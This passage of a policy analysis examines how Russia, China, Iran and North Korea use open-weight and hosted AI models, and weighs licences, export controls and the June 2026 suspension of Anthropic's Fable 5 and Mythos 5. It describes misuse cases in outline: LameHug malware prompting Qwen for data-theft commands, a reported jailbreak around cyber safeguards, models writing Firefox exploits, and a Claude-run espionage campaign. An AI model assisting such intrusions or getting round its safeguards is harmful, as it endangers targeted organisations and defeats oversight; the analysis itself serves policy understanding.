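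CopyCop was a working operation that used an open-weight model, although its link to the Russian state is an analyst's judgement. The main benefit of the model was independence from providers. The operators did not need an American model for this, because by 2025 Mistral in France and Alibaba in China had published models of similar size that could also write a plausible news article.

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described LameHug, a malicious program that used a Chinese open-weight model. Attackers had emailed it to Ukrainian officials. CERT-UA attributed it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence.

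The malware LameHug sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder, an Alibaba model running on a Hugging Face service. The model returned commands for collecting details about the infected computer and copying documents from it. Hackers can write such commands themselves, so the model added little to what the malware could do. But using the model may have made the malware harder for antivirus software to recognise, because the commands were not stored in the malware's file.

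Russian companies also build civilian products on foreign weights. T-Bank, under US sanctions since July 2023, released two Russian-language models in December 2024 and said they were based on Qwen 2.5. The sanctions can make it hard for the bank to pay an American supplier, but it could download Alibaba's Qwen without paying or signing a contract.

There is strong evidence that adversary states use AI in drones, but only weak evidence that they use open-weight models in them. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that Russia uses a small civilian computer from Nvidia, the Jetson Orin, in several types of strike weapon. Dubow's *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (2026) reports that a drone with no connection to its operator chose its own targets in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians.

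A computer module found in a weapon does not by itself show which model ran on it. Russian developers could have started with openly published image-recognition models, such as the YOLO family that American researchers introduced in 2015, or trained their own. These models are much smaller than those behind chatbots. Kontur's *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, a study of 106 Russian companies published in October 2026, found that drone developers mainly use AI to navigate without GPS and to recognise people and vehicles.

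For drone development, good training images may matter more than access to the latest language model. Russia's defence ministry now gives drone developers combat data, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*. Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026) reports that some Russian developers also used Claude, a hosted model, to write software for drone swarms.

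### Iran and North Korea

Iranian developers have built openly on Llama. In January 2024 a University of Tehran team released PersianMind, a Persian-language model based on Llama 2. Later that year the Iranian company Part AI released Dorna, based on Llama 3. Neither has a declared military purpose. They are evidence that one of the strictest US embargoes did not keep Iranian engineers from obtaining Llama's weights and adapting them to Persian. The developers could have used multilingual models from other countries instead, though perhaps with weaker results in Persian.

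A January 2024 study by Hyuk Kim for the website 38 North described North Korean AI research on war games and the safety of nuclear reactors. That research suggests that the country has engineers who could run and adapt today's open language models, though the work did not depend on them. Microsoft reported in June 2025 that North Koreans seeking remote computer jobs under false names had used an AI tool called Faceswap to put their own photographs on stolen identity documents. Face-swapping software is free to download and runs on an ordinary graphics card. Older photo editors could produce the same forgery, but that took more time and skill.

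Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have also described Iranian and North Korean hackers using hosted models. These reports cannot show how much either state uses open weights, because a provider sees only activity on its own service. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* suggests that smaller states rely more on open models than China does. If so, a capable new release could matter a great deal to North Korea, which has no frontier laboratory.

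### Licences that forbid military use

Dawn reports that Meta's terms for Llama prohibit its use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The terms also prohibit disinformation, so both ChatBIT's developers and CopyCop violated them.

A licence works only if the developer can detect a breach and penalise it. Meta learned of ChatBIT because the researchers published a paper. Llama 2's licence gives California courts jurisdiction over disputes, but a Chinese military institute has little reason to appear there and probably has no property there to lose. Meta can also ask Hugging Face to remove modified versions that break the terms, but that does not remove the copies people already have.

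Within days of the ChatBIT report, Meta gave US military contractors permission to use Llama. Fortune (2024) noted that the Chinese researchers had already been using it for similar purposes without permission. The ban on military use had restrained American contractors, who have reason to respect a licence, more than it did the PLA.

Chinese developers' bans on military use were no more effective. The licences for Zhipu's ChatGLM models and DeepSeek's early models prohibited such use, but a research academy belonging to Norinco obtained a patent in May 2025 for an intelligence model based on ChatGLM, and TRS built on DeepSeek in 2024 while selling to the PLA. Both would have broken the terms unless the developers gave separate permission.

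The newer licences for Chinese models no longer ban military use. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba and DeepSeek loosened their terms in 2025 by releasing Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence and R1 under the MIT licence. Both are standard software licences that allow almost any use.

### Which controls could have stopped these uses

| Case | Best evidence | Were American weights involved? | Control that might have worked |
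|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Research paper | Yes, but a Chinese model of the same size was available | Meta withholding the weights, with limited effect |
| PLA tools based on DeepSeek, Qwen or GLM | Procurement notices, some contracts and suppliers' claims | Usually not; some DeepSeek models derive from Llama | Chip controls, which could limit how widely the PLA uses the larger models |
| CopyCop | Fielded system; analysts infer the state link | Yes, but other models would do | Meta withholding the weights, with limited effect |
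| LameHug | Fielded malware; moderate confidence in the state link | No, but the host was American | Hugging Face refusing access |
| T-Bank's models | Public release | No | No US control on the weights; only Alibaba or Beijing could have withheld them |
| Russian AI-guided drones | Fielded weapons | Unknown | Controls on small computer modules and the firms that resell them |
| PersianMind and Dorna | Public release | Yes | Meta withholding the weights, with limited effect |

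Most of the controls in the table act on something other than the weights. LameHug's makers depended on Hugging Face because they used its service instead of running the model themselves. If they had rented a server and installed Qwen on it, the attack would have needed more preparation, but Hugging Face could not have interrupted it.

A licence requirement limited to frontier models would not have covered the Llama cases. Developers usually estimate training computation as six operations per parameter for each token. By that method, Llama 2 13B took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 about 7 × 10^23. The AI Diffusion Rule set its threshold at 10^26, more than a hundred times higher than either. DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of the threshold. To stop uses like ChatBIT and CopyCop, a government would have had to restrict small models that universities and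 ordinary companies also use, and persuade other countries to do the same.

Chip controls similarly do little to prevent the use of the smallest models. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes, so CopyCop's operators could have generated articles on a single gaming graphics card.

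## Whether other models make up for the ones denied

In most of those cases, the user could have done much the same work with a different model. Critics of export controls argue from this that when a government withholds a model, the adversary loses only the difference between that model and the best one it can get elsewhere.

The size of the loss also depends on the task. Suppose a hacking unit wants a model that can break into a company's network without human help:

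- If a model it can already download is good enough, withholding a better one makes little difference.
- If no model in the world is good enough yet, withholding one also makes little difference.
- If only the withheld model is good enough, the control protects company networks until somebody publishes a model that can do the job.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many tasks only closed models can do. It sorts tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. In early 2026, open and closed models could both do tasks of under eight hours, and neither could do tasks of more than twelve. Only closed models could do the tasks in between, and open models caught up about four months later.

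Adversaries also differ in which other models they can get. The Chinese government can presumably also use models that Chinese companies keep closed, which according to Cheung and Wang include ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max. Russia, Iran and North Korea depend much more on the models that foreign developers publish, so the lag of open-weight models behind closed American ones is a fair measure of what those three countries can get. China's access is at least as good as the lag suggests and may be better.

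### The best downloadable models in late 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in days. For each major open-weight model, he counted back from the public release of its weights to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. The scores come from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, whose Progress Index puts models from different years on one scale.

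| Model | Developer | Weights public | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, United States | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | December 2026 | 175 days |

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. The Chinese model was therefore about three months ahead. If Washington had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, an Iranian laboratory could still have downloaded the better model from Moonshot.

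Other developers also publish capable models. Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and DeepSeek released V4-Pro in the spring. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, The Next Web reported.

The strongest open models are hard to run because they are so large. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Mozilla grouped models by the hardware they need and compared their scores on another Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index. The best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the leader, and the best one that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. A state with few chips therefore has a poorer substitute than the lag in the table implies.

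### From a score gap to months

The research group Epoch AI tracks the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. This gives a rough way to convert a gap into months:

lag in months ≈ (best closed score − best open score) ÷ 14 × 12

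A 7-point gap is then about six months. On 1 September 2026, Mozilla put the gap at 5 points, or a little over four months.

Converting points into months is less reliable when closed models have just improved sharply, as they did in November. *The Epoch Brief* gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI score of 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) and its successor, Fable 5.2, 174 on 11 November. Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis scale. If the two are also level on the ECI, Kimi is 8 points behind Fable 5.2, which converts to nearly seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12). But Fable 5.1, the model Kimi would match, had come out only three months earlier.

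Both figures can be right. Raschka's method measures how long ago a closed model had Kimi's abilities. The formula estimates how long open models would take to reach Fable 5.2's score at the average pace of the past two years. Anthropic's best score had risen 8 points in about ten weeks, roughly three times that pace. If closed models kept improving that fast, open models could stay three months behind while the gap in ability grew.

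A similar difference showed up in June. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2, then a leading open model, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But it scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, against 60 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.

The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 at 158 but gives a range of 155 to 166, and the range for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the same month, is 148 to 159. A difference of a point or two between models therefore means little. It is more certain that open models trail the leading models by a few months, because that pattern has held over many releases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

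*Prediction* (Dborin, June 2026) extrapolated a shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not believe the forecast, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. The doubt was justified, since EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index. Distillation may partly explain why the lag is so short, and China's chip shortage may partly explain why it has not disappeared.

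These dates give an estimate of how long the June 2026 order to Anthropic could have delayed an adversary if Washington had kept it in force. Fable 5, one of the two models it covered, came out on 9 June. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher when its weights came out on 4 November. On this general measure, the delay would have been about five months at most, and less if the adversary could use an equally good hosted model from another American company.

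### Larger gaps in cyberattacks and biology

An average can hide a long lag in the one field a government cares about. If an open model is four months behind in nine of an index's ten fields and a year behind in the tenth, its average lag is 4.8 months.

Cyberattacks are one such field. In October 2026 Epoch found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). That spring, Epoch had put the average lag in general abilities at four months.

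Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported two kinds of test in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The first used 70 short tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as the best closed models released four months before it. In the second, models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack had 32 steps, and the testers estimated that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been the best of its time.

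The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute also treats the longer test as weaker evidence, because it used fewer simulated networks than short tasks. But it is plausible that the lag grows with the length of the attack, because a model that makes slightly more mistakes at each step is much less likely to complete 32 steps in a row.

A joint American and British test of Kimi K3 that month found a larger difference on *ExploitBench*, a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to exploit software flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, making the target run any code the attacker chooses, while the most capable closed models averaged 20 such successes with their safeguards off. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at cyber tasks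 than the strongest closed American models.

On 8 December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new model matched Mythos 5, the other model in the June order, on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. Comparable cyber abilities were therefore available for download about five months after Mythos 5's release.

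Even a model that is months behind the best can be dangerous. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the fix appears in the public source code before users receive the update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to identify the flaws and write working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker with GLM-5.3 can do this whether or not a better closed model exists.

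General indexes may also make open models look better than they are, because developers can train, deliberately or not, on test questions that are already public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also warn against comparing all models on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. Once every leading model gets nearly all the answers right, the scores no longer show which model is better.

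Few public estimates give the lag in months for biology. A high general score is weak evidence of ability in biology, because a model trained without hazardous biological material can still be excellent at programming. Safeguards also matter, because a weaker open model without refusals could be more useful to a weapons programme than a closed model that has more information about viruses but refuses to discuss them.

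### How widely people use Chinese models

Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time in 2025, according to Cheung and Wang. They also cite a March 2026 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The report found that Alibaba's Qwen had more than 100,000 modified versions built by developers, more than any other model family on Hugging Face. By August 2026 Qwen had passed one billion downloads and 200,000 modified versions, according to Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026).

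Figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, are closer to actual use. Takshashila reports that Chinese open models' share there rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in late 2025. On 3 August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google as the developer with the most weekly text requests, a position Google had held for 51 weeks. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models that month had open weights and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

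Neither source measures the whole market. Automated systems can download the same file many times, so a billion downloads can come from far fewer users. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. In Mozilla's survey of developers, half used both open and closed models, so many people who adopt a Chinese model have not given up American ones.

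The commission's paper, *Two Loops*, argues that wide use strengthens China in a way that chip controls do not address. In a passage quoted by longform.social (2026), the commission says that American controls target the chips used to train frontier models, but Chinese factories can run open models on less hardware and collect data from their own production. That data could improve China's industrial AI even if its best general models stayed behind. This part of the argument is a forecast that the download figures do not test.

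### Whether American restrictions push other countries towards China

In late June 2026, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, former US official Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would "at least on the margin" prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier ones. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported the remark. Opponents of controls often go further and claim that American restrictions are the reason other countries turn to China.

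The timing does not fit the stronger claim, because most of the rise on OpenRouter came before the end of 2025, months before the order. An earlier American measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, may have played some part. It would have limited how much computing power many countries could buy, but Chinese models continued to gain after the government abandoned it. DeepSeek rose to first place after the June order, but Chinese developers also released strong models that summer.

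Governments give other reasons for their choices. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) attributes most of the appeal of downloadable models to cost and control. A downloaded model is cheap, runs on a country's own machines and cannot be switched off from abroad. American pressure can also discourage the use of Chinese models. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day after the United States objected.

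The best data on governments come from CNAS, which tracks "sovereign AI" projects, which governments back to make their countries less dependent on foreign AI. Most of the projects that name a starting model have adapted a foreign open-weight one. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), three-fifths of those foreign models are American, and Meta's Llama is the most common. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025, but by mid-2026 they appeared in projects in six countries: Egypt, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates.

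The shift is real but small, and it is based on small numbers. An earlier edition of the index contained only 23 language-model projects that used an existing base model, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. The latest data end in June 2026, too early to show much effect of the order to Anthropic.

Fear of losing access also leads some governments to avoid depending on either power's models. CNAS reports that about 40 per cent of the model projects it tracks now train a model from scratch, a record, partly because of worry about a foreign cutoff. All these models are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Some are still good enough for a particular job. The canton of Ticino adapted Switzerland's Apertus model, and the result translates confidential documents better than one of Meta's Llama models.

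American restrictions have therefore probably added a little to a shift that low prices and downloadable weights had already started. Repeated cutoffs could add more, since each one makes American suppliers look less reliable. The shift affects denial only indirectly. A Thai ministry that adopts Qwen does not give the Russian army a better model, but foreign customers help pay for the next Chinese release. Sharma notes that Moonshot's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since it launched Kimi K3.

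### What would change if Beijing held back its best models

The substitution argument holds only if somebody keeps publishing models. In practice this mostly means Chinese companies, and their government may not always let them.

In August, Webster (2026) judged in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness against control. Xi Jinping had called for both in a July speech. By 1 October, Fedasiuk (2026) thought, in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain free to download. Two weeks later, the Chinese government proposed its export controls on AI. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a sign that Beijing's long support for open-weight models may be shifting.

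Officials have considered going further. The strictest option discussed at the Commerce Ministry's talks with developers that summer was a ban on public release, according to CNAS (2026). The October draft would instead make open release eligible for an automatic licence.

Chinese developers have commercial reasons to resist a ban. Z.AI kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but began publishing its models after DeepSeek published R1. Li Zixuan, one of its product directors, said in an interview that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service, so Z.AI had to publish its models to enter that market (quoted in Cheung and Wang).

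If Beijing nevertheless stopped the release of new frontier weights in January 2027, Russia and Iran would keep the models they had already downloaded, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. These would fall behind newer models by about 14 ECI points a year, or by more if the recent pace continued.

Other countries' developers would also continue to publish. American open-weight models were about three months behind Chinese ones in December 2026, so if that gap held, an American company would publish something better than Kimi K3.1 Pro by about the spring. US law would let Iran download it. A Chinese ban would therefore delay these states by only a few months unless the United States and France also restricted their own developers. The delay could be longer if American companies publish mainly to compete with free Chinese models, because a ban would remove much of their reason to publish.

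Under the October draft, Russia could still use new Chinese models over the internet, but the Chinese government could order a provider to record Russian users' questions or close their accounts. Chinese legal scholars likewise complain that using foreign hosted models sends data out of the country and lets the supplier end the service at any time. A Russian software company might accept those risks, but Russian military intelligence would have good reason not to send secret documents to a Chinese server.

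Beijing could also make exceptions, licensing a restricted model for local installation in Moscow but refusing it to a country it trusted less. Russia might then receive better weights than anyone else outside China, and Beijing would gain influence over Russia that it does not have while anyone can download the weights. Iran could hope for the same treatment but would have less to offer.

The change would probably affect North Korea least. The draft restricts only very large or top-ranked models, and a country with few advanced chips would struggle to run a successor to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. Small models like those behind CopyCop's fake news articles would remain free to download.

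How much countries such as Egypt and Thailand lose by relying on Chinese models depends on how easily they can change supplier. Sharma argues that their real dependence is on the next release. A ministry that can retrain an American or French model within a few months can still switch. Switching becomes harder as its engineers, software and data centres come to depend on one Chinese model family. Some governments are also buying the Huawei chips and cloud services that Chinese companies sell alongside the free weights.

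## Cutting foreign users off from hosted models

American providers of hosted models refuse many foreign users by choice. It is unsettled whether the US government can order them to.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Until June 2026, BIS consistently held that using software online is not an export. It explained this view in three advisory opinions, which are replies to companies that ask how the rules apply to them. In 2009 it treated renting out computing power as a service and said that the provider was not the exporter of data its customers produced. The 2011 opinion dealt with foreign technicians who maintain a cloud provider's systems, and the 2014 opinion with software that customers use online without downloading it. Mayer Brown summarises the three opinions as meaning that remote access is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Companies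 widely rely on the opinions, which were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026.

A question to a hosted model seems to fit that description, because the user receives an answer but not the weights. The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic nevertheless treated access to a model as an export. The department did not withdraw the opinions or explain how the order was consistent with them.

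The department also treated the model itself as controlled "technology" for the first time. The Export Control Reform Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the order did not name such an item. The EAR's definition includes the word "models", but that wording goes back at least to 1996 and has nothing to do with AI. Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading, that BIS was concerned only with what these particular models could produce, such as working attack code. That reading would leave most hosted models outside export control.

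Congress may settle the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would extend export controls to remote access, defined as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection, according to a summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. Its supporters have mainly been concerned with rented chips, but the definition could also cover hosted models if a model counts as an item. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee and appears to have gone no further by December 2026. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

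Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power it claimed in June, since Congress would not otherwise need to grant it. The three opinions are better evidence against BIS's claim than the bill is, because legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

### Who exports a model's answer

An answer that contains controlled information may be an export even if access to the model is not, and someone may then be liable for sending it.

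Just Security argues that the exporter would be the company that developed the model and runs the service. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item. The company has that authority because it decides who gets an account and what the model will refuse, while the user abroad is the recipient and so cannot be the exporter. Civil penalties under the export rules do not depend on fault, so the company could be liable even if the user obtained the answer with a jailbreak.

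The company might reply that, under BIS's 2009 opinion, a provider does not export what its customers produce on its machines. But the comparison is weak because a customer who rents a computer supplies the program and data, while the user of a hosted model may supply only a question and get all the technical knowledge from the company's model.

The exclusion for published information would only partly protect the company. Models learn largely from public web pages, and an answer that repeats such a page is outside the controls. But a model can also combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published. Sending those instructions to one customer does not publish them, because the public cannot read them. The State Department's rules on weapons data also recognise fewer ways of making information public than the EAR do, so an answer could be uncontrolled under the EAR and still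 need State Department approval.

Developers cannot realistically check each answer against these rules. An expert may need hours to classify one piece of technical information, and whether the answer is allowed also depends on the user's nationality, which the user can lie about. If developers blocked every subject the rules touch, including much of aerospace and advanced manufacturing, their models would be of little use to engineers and students. Just Security recommends that the agencies concentrate on the most sensitive fields and accept that some answers containing controlled information will get through.

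### The order of 12 June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June, has safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and was available only to approved users.

According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, a US company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to Politico reporting cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

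At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign person anywhere in the world access to either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

Lutnick cited the power to control emerging technologies under section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. A model that can find unknown software flaws and write attacks on them plausibly carries that risk. But section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, while the letter applied to foreigners of any nationality, whether or not they had ties to an intelligence service. Mayer Brown describes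 a worldwide requirement on this basis as unprecedented.

Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. An internet address gives a rough location but not a nationality, and the order covered a French engineer on a work visa in Boston but not an American in Paris. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone that evening and left its older models on.

Business customers would have faced the same difficulty if the models had remained available to Americans. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that foreign staff could use a model without logging in to it. A sales tool or an automated agent might pass their requests to Fable 5 in the background, particularly if the software always switched to the newest model.

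Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the reason for the order. It says officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, known flaws. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Before release, the US and British governments, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. The Commerce Department has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic's account is complete.

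On 23 June Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

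Three days later, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Bove reports that the partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic described them as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

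Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. The third letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), expressly included deemed exports, so foreign employees no longer needed a licence either. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports these terms in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, based on a copy of the letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic also said it would let federal agencies test its frontier models before release. It planned to develop a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed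 or the company broke its commitments.

No news outlet appears to have reported a ruling in Legion's case by December 2026. The third letter gave Legion most of what it wanted a week after it sued, which probably left the judge little to decide. No court has therefore ruled on whether BIS can treat access to a hosted model as an export, and the department could make the same claim again.

### What the order cost adversaries, defenders and allies

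The order kept two models from adversary states for 18 days. Fable 5 had been public for only three days before that, so few foreign users could have come to depend on it. Foreign users could also keep using older Claude models and other American companies' models if they could get past the providers' own restrictions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. All the state-linked hacking, propaganda and weapons work in it involved models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families, which the order never covered. The only case involving Fable concerned distillation. This shows that models outside the order were good enough for much of the work these users wanted to do. It does not prove that no foreign spy misused Fable 5, because Anthropic can report only what it detected and had an interest in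 making the order look unnecessary.

Officials had to act before they could know how serious the jailbreak was. If it had given the public all of Mythos 5's hacking abilities, an adversary would have gained something it could not download until Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro about five months later. In that case, a short suspension while Anthropic fixed the weakness would have been reasonable. But a suspension did not have to depend on nationality. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and the order, read literally, would have left the models available to them.

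Organisations that protect power stations, banks and government networks lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. Everyone else lost Fable 5 for 18 days, with a few hours' notice at most. In this respect the order disrupted defenders more than attackers, because defenders had been using these models openly and built them into their work.

Allies received no better treatment than adversaries. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who found it absurd to favour selling advanced chips to China while barring Britain from America's best models. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch". Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that Chinese-born researchers would leave American laboratories for China.

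Other reports of damage are less convincing. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model two days after the order, and Graylin and Rosenwasser count it among the responses. Two days is too short to train a model, so the order can have affected only the timing of the release or how the city presented it. The same is true of Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released a day earlier.

Anthropic also bore some responsibility for the government's reaction, because it had described an earlier Mythos model as too dangerous for wide release. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, thought a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

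On the public evidence, the order harmed defenders and allies more than adversaries. The government did gain commitments from Anthropic on testing and reporting, which may matter more in the long run than cutting off access for 18 days. It might have obtained these without an order, since OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 on request. But OpenAI had by then just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

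A published rule would have done less damage to confidence. Mayer Brown notes that BIS has a temporary category, 0Y521, for new technologies not yet on the control list. If BIS used this category to specify which abilities concern it, developers could test for them before release, and foreign customers would know which models they might lose access to.

### How providers restrict access by country and ownership

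OpenAI and Anthropic had closed their services to the main adversary states long before the order. Each publishes a list of the countries where it offers its models, and neither list includes China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. US sanctions also limit what American companies may provide to Iran and North Korea, but the restriction on ordinary customers in China is the companies' own policy.

In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from countries not on its list of supported countries, which cut off Chinese developers who had been building products on its models. In September 2025 Anthropic, which already restricted access by location, also stopped serving any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region such as China. Until then, a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore could buy access openly.

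An ownership rule covers the Singapore subsidiary, which location checks miss because its staff really are there. But Anthropic has to find out who owns each customer, and a company can hide its owner by registering through a nominee. The rule works best on large, established firms that sign contracts under their own names.

### State-linked users whom the providers found anyway

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. The model carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.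 Over about ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them.

OpenAI's recent cases mostly concern propaganda. In February 2026 it reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert operations, and OpenAI inferred from these reports a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026)). In August it banned accounts in Russia that were promoting a supposed expert community in Israel (OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026)).

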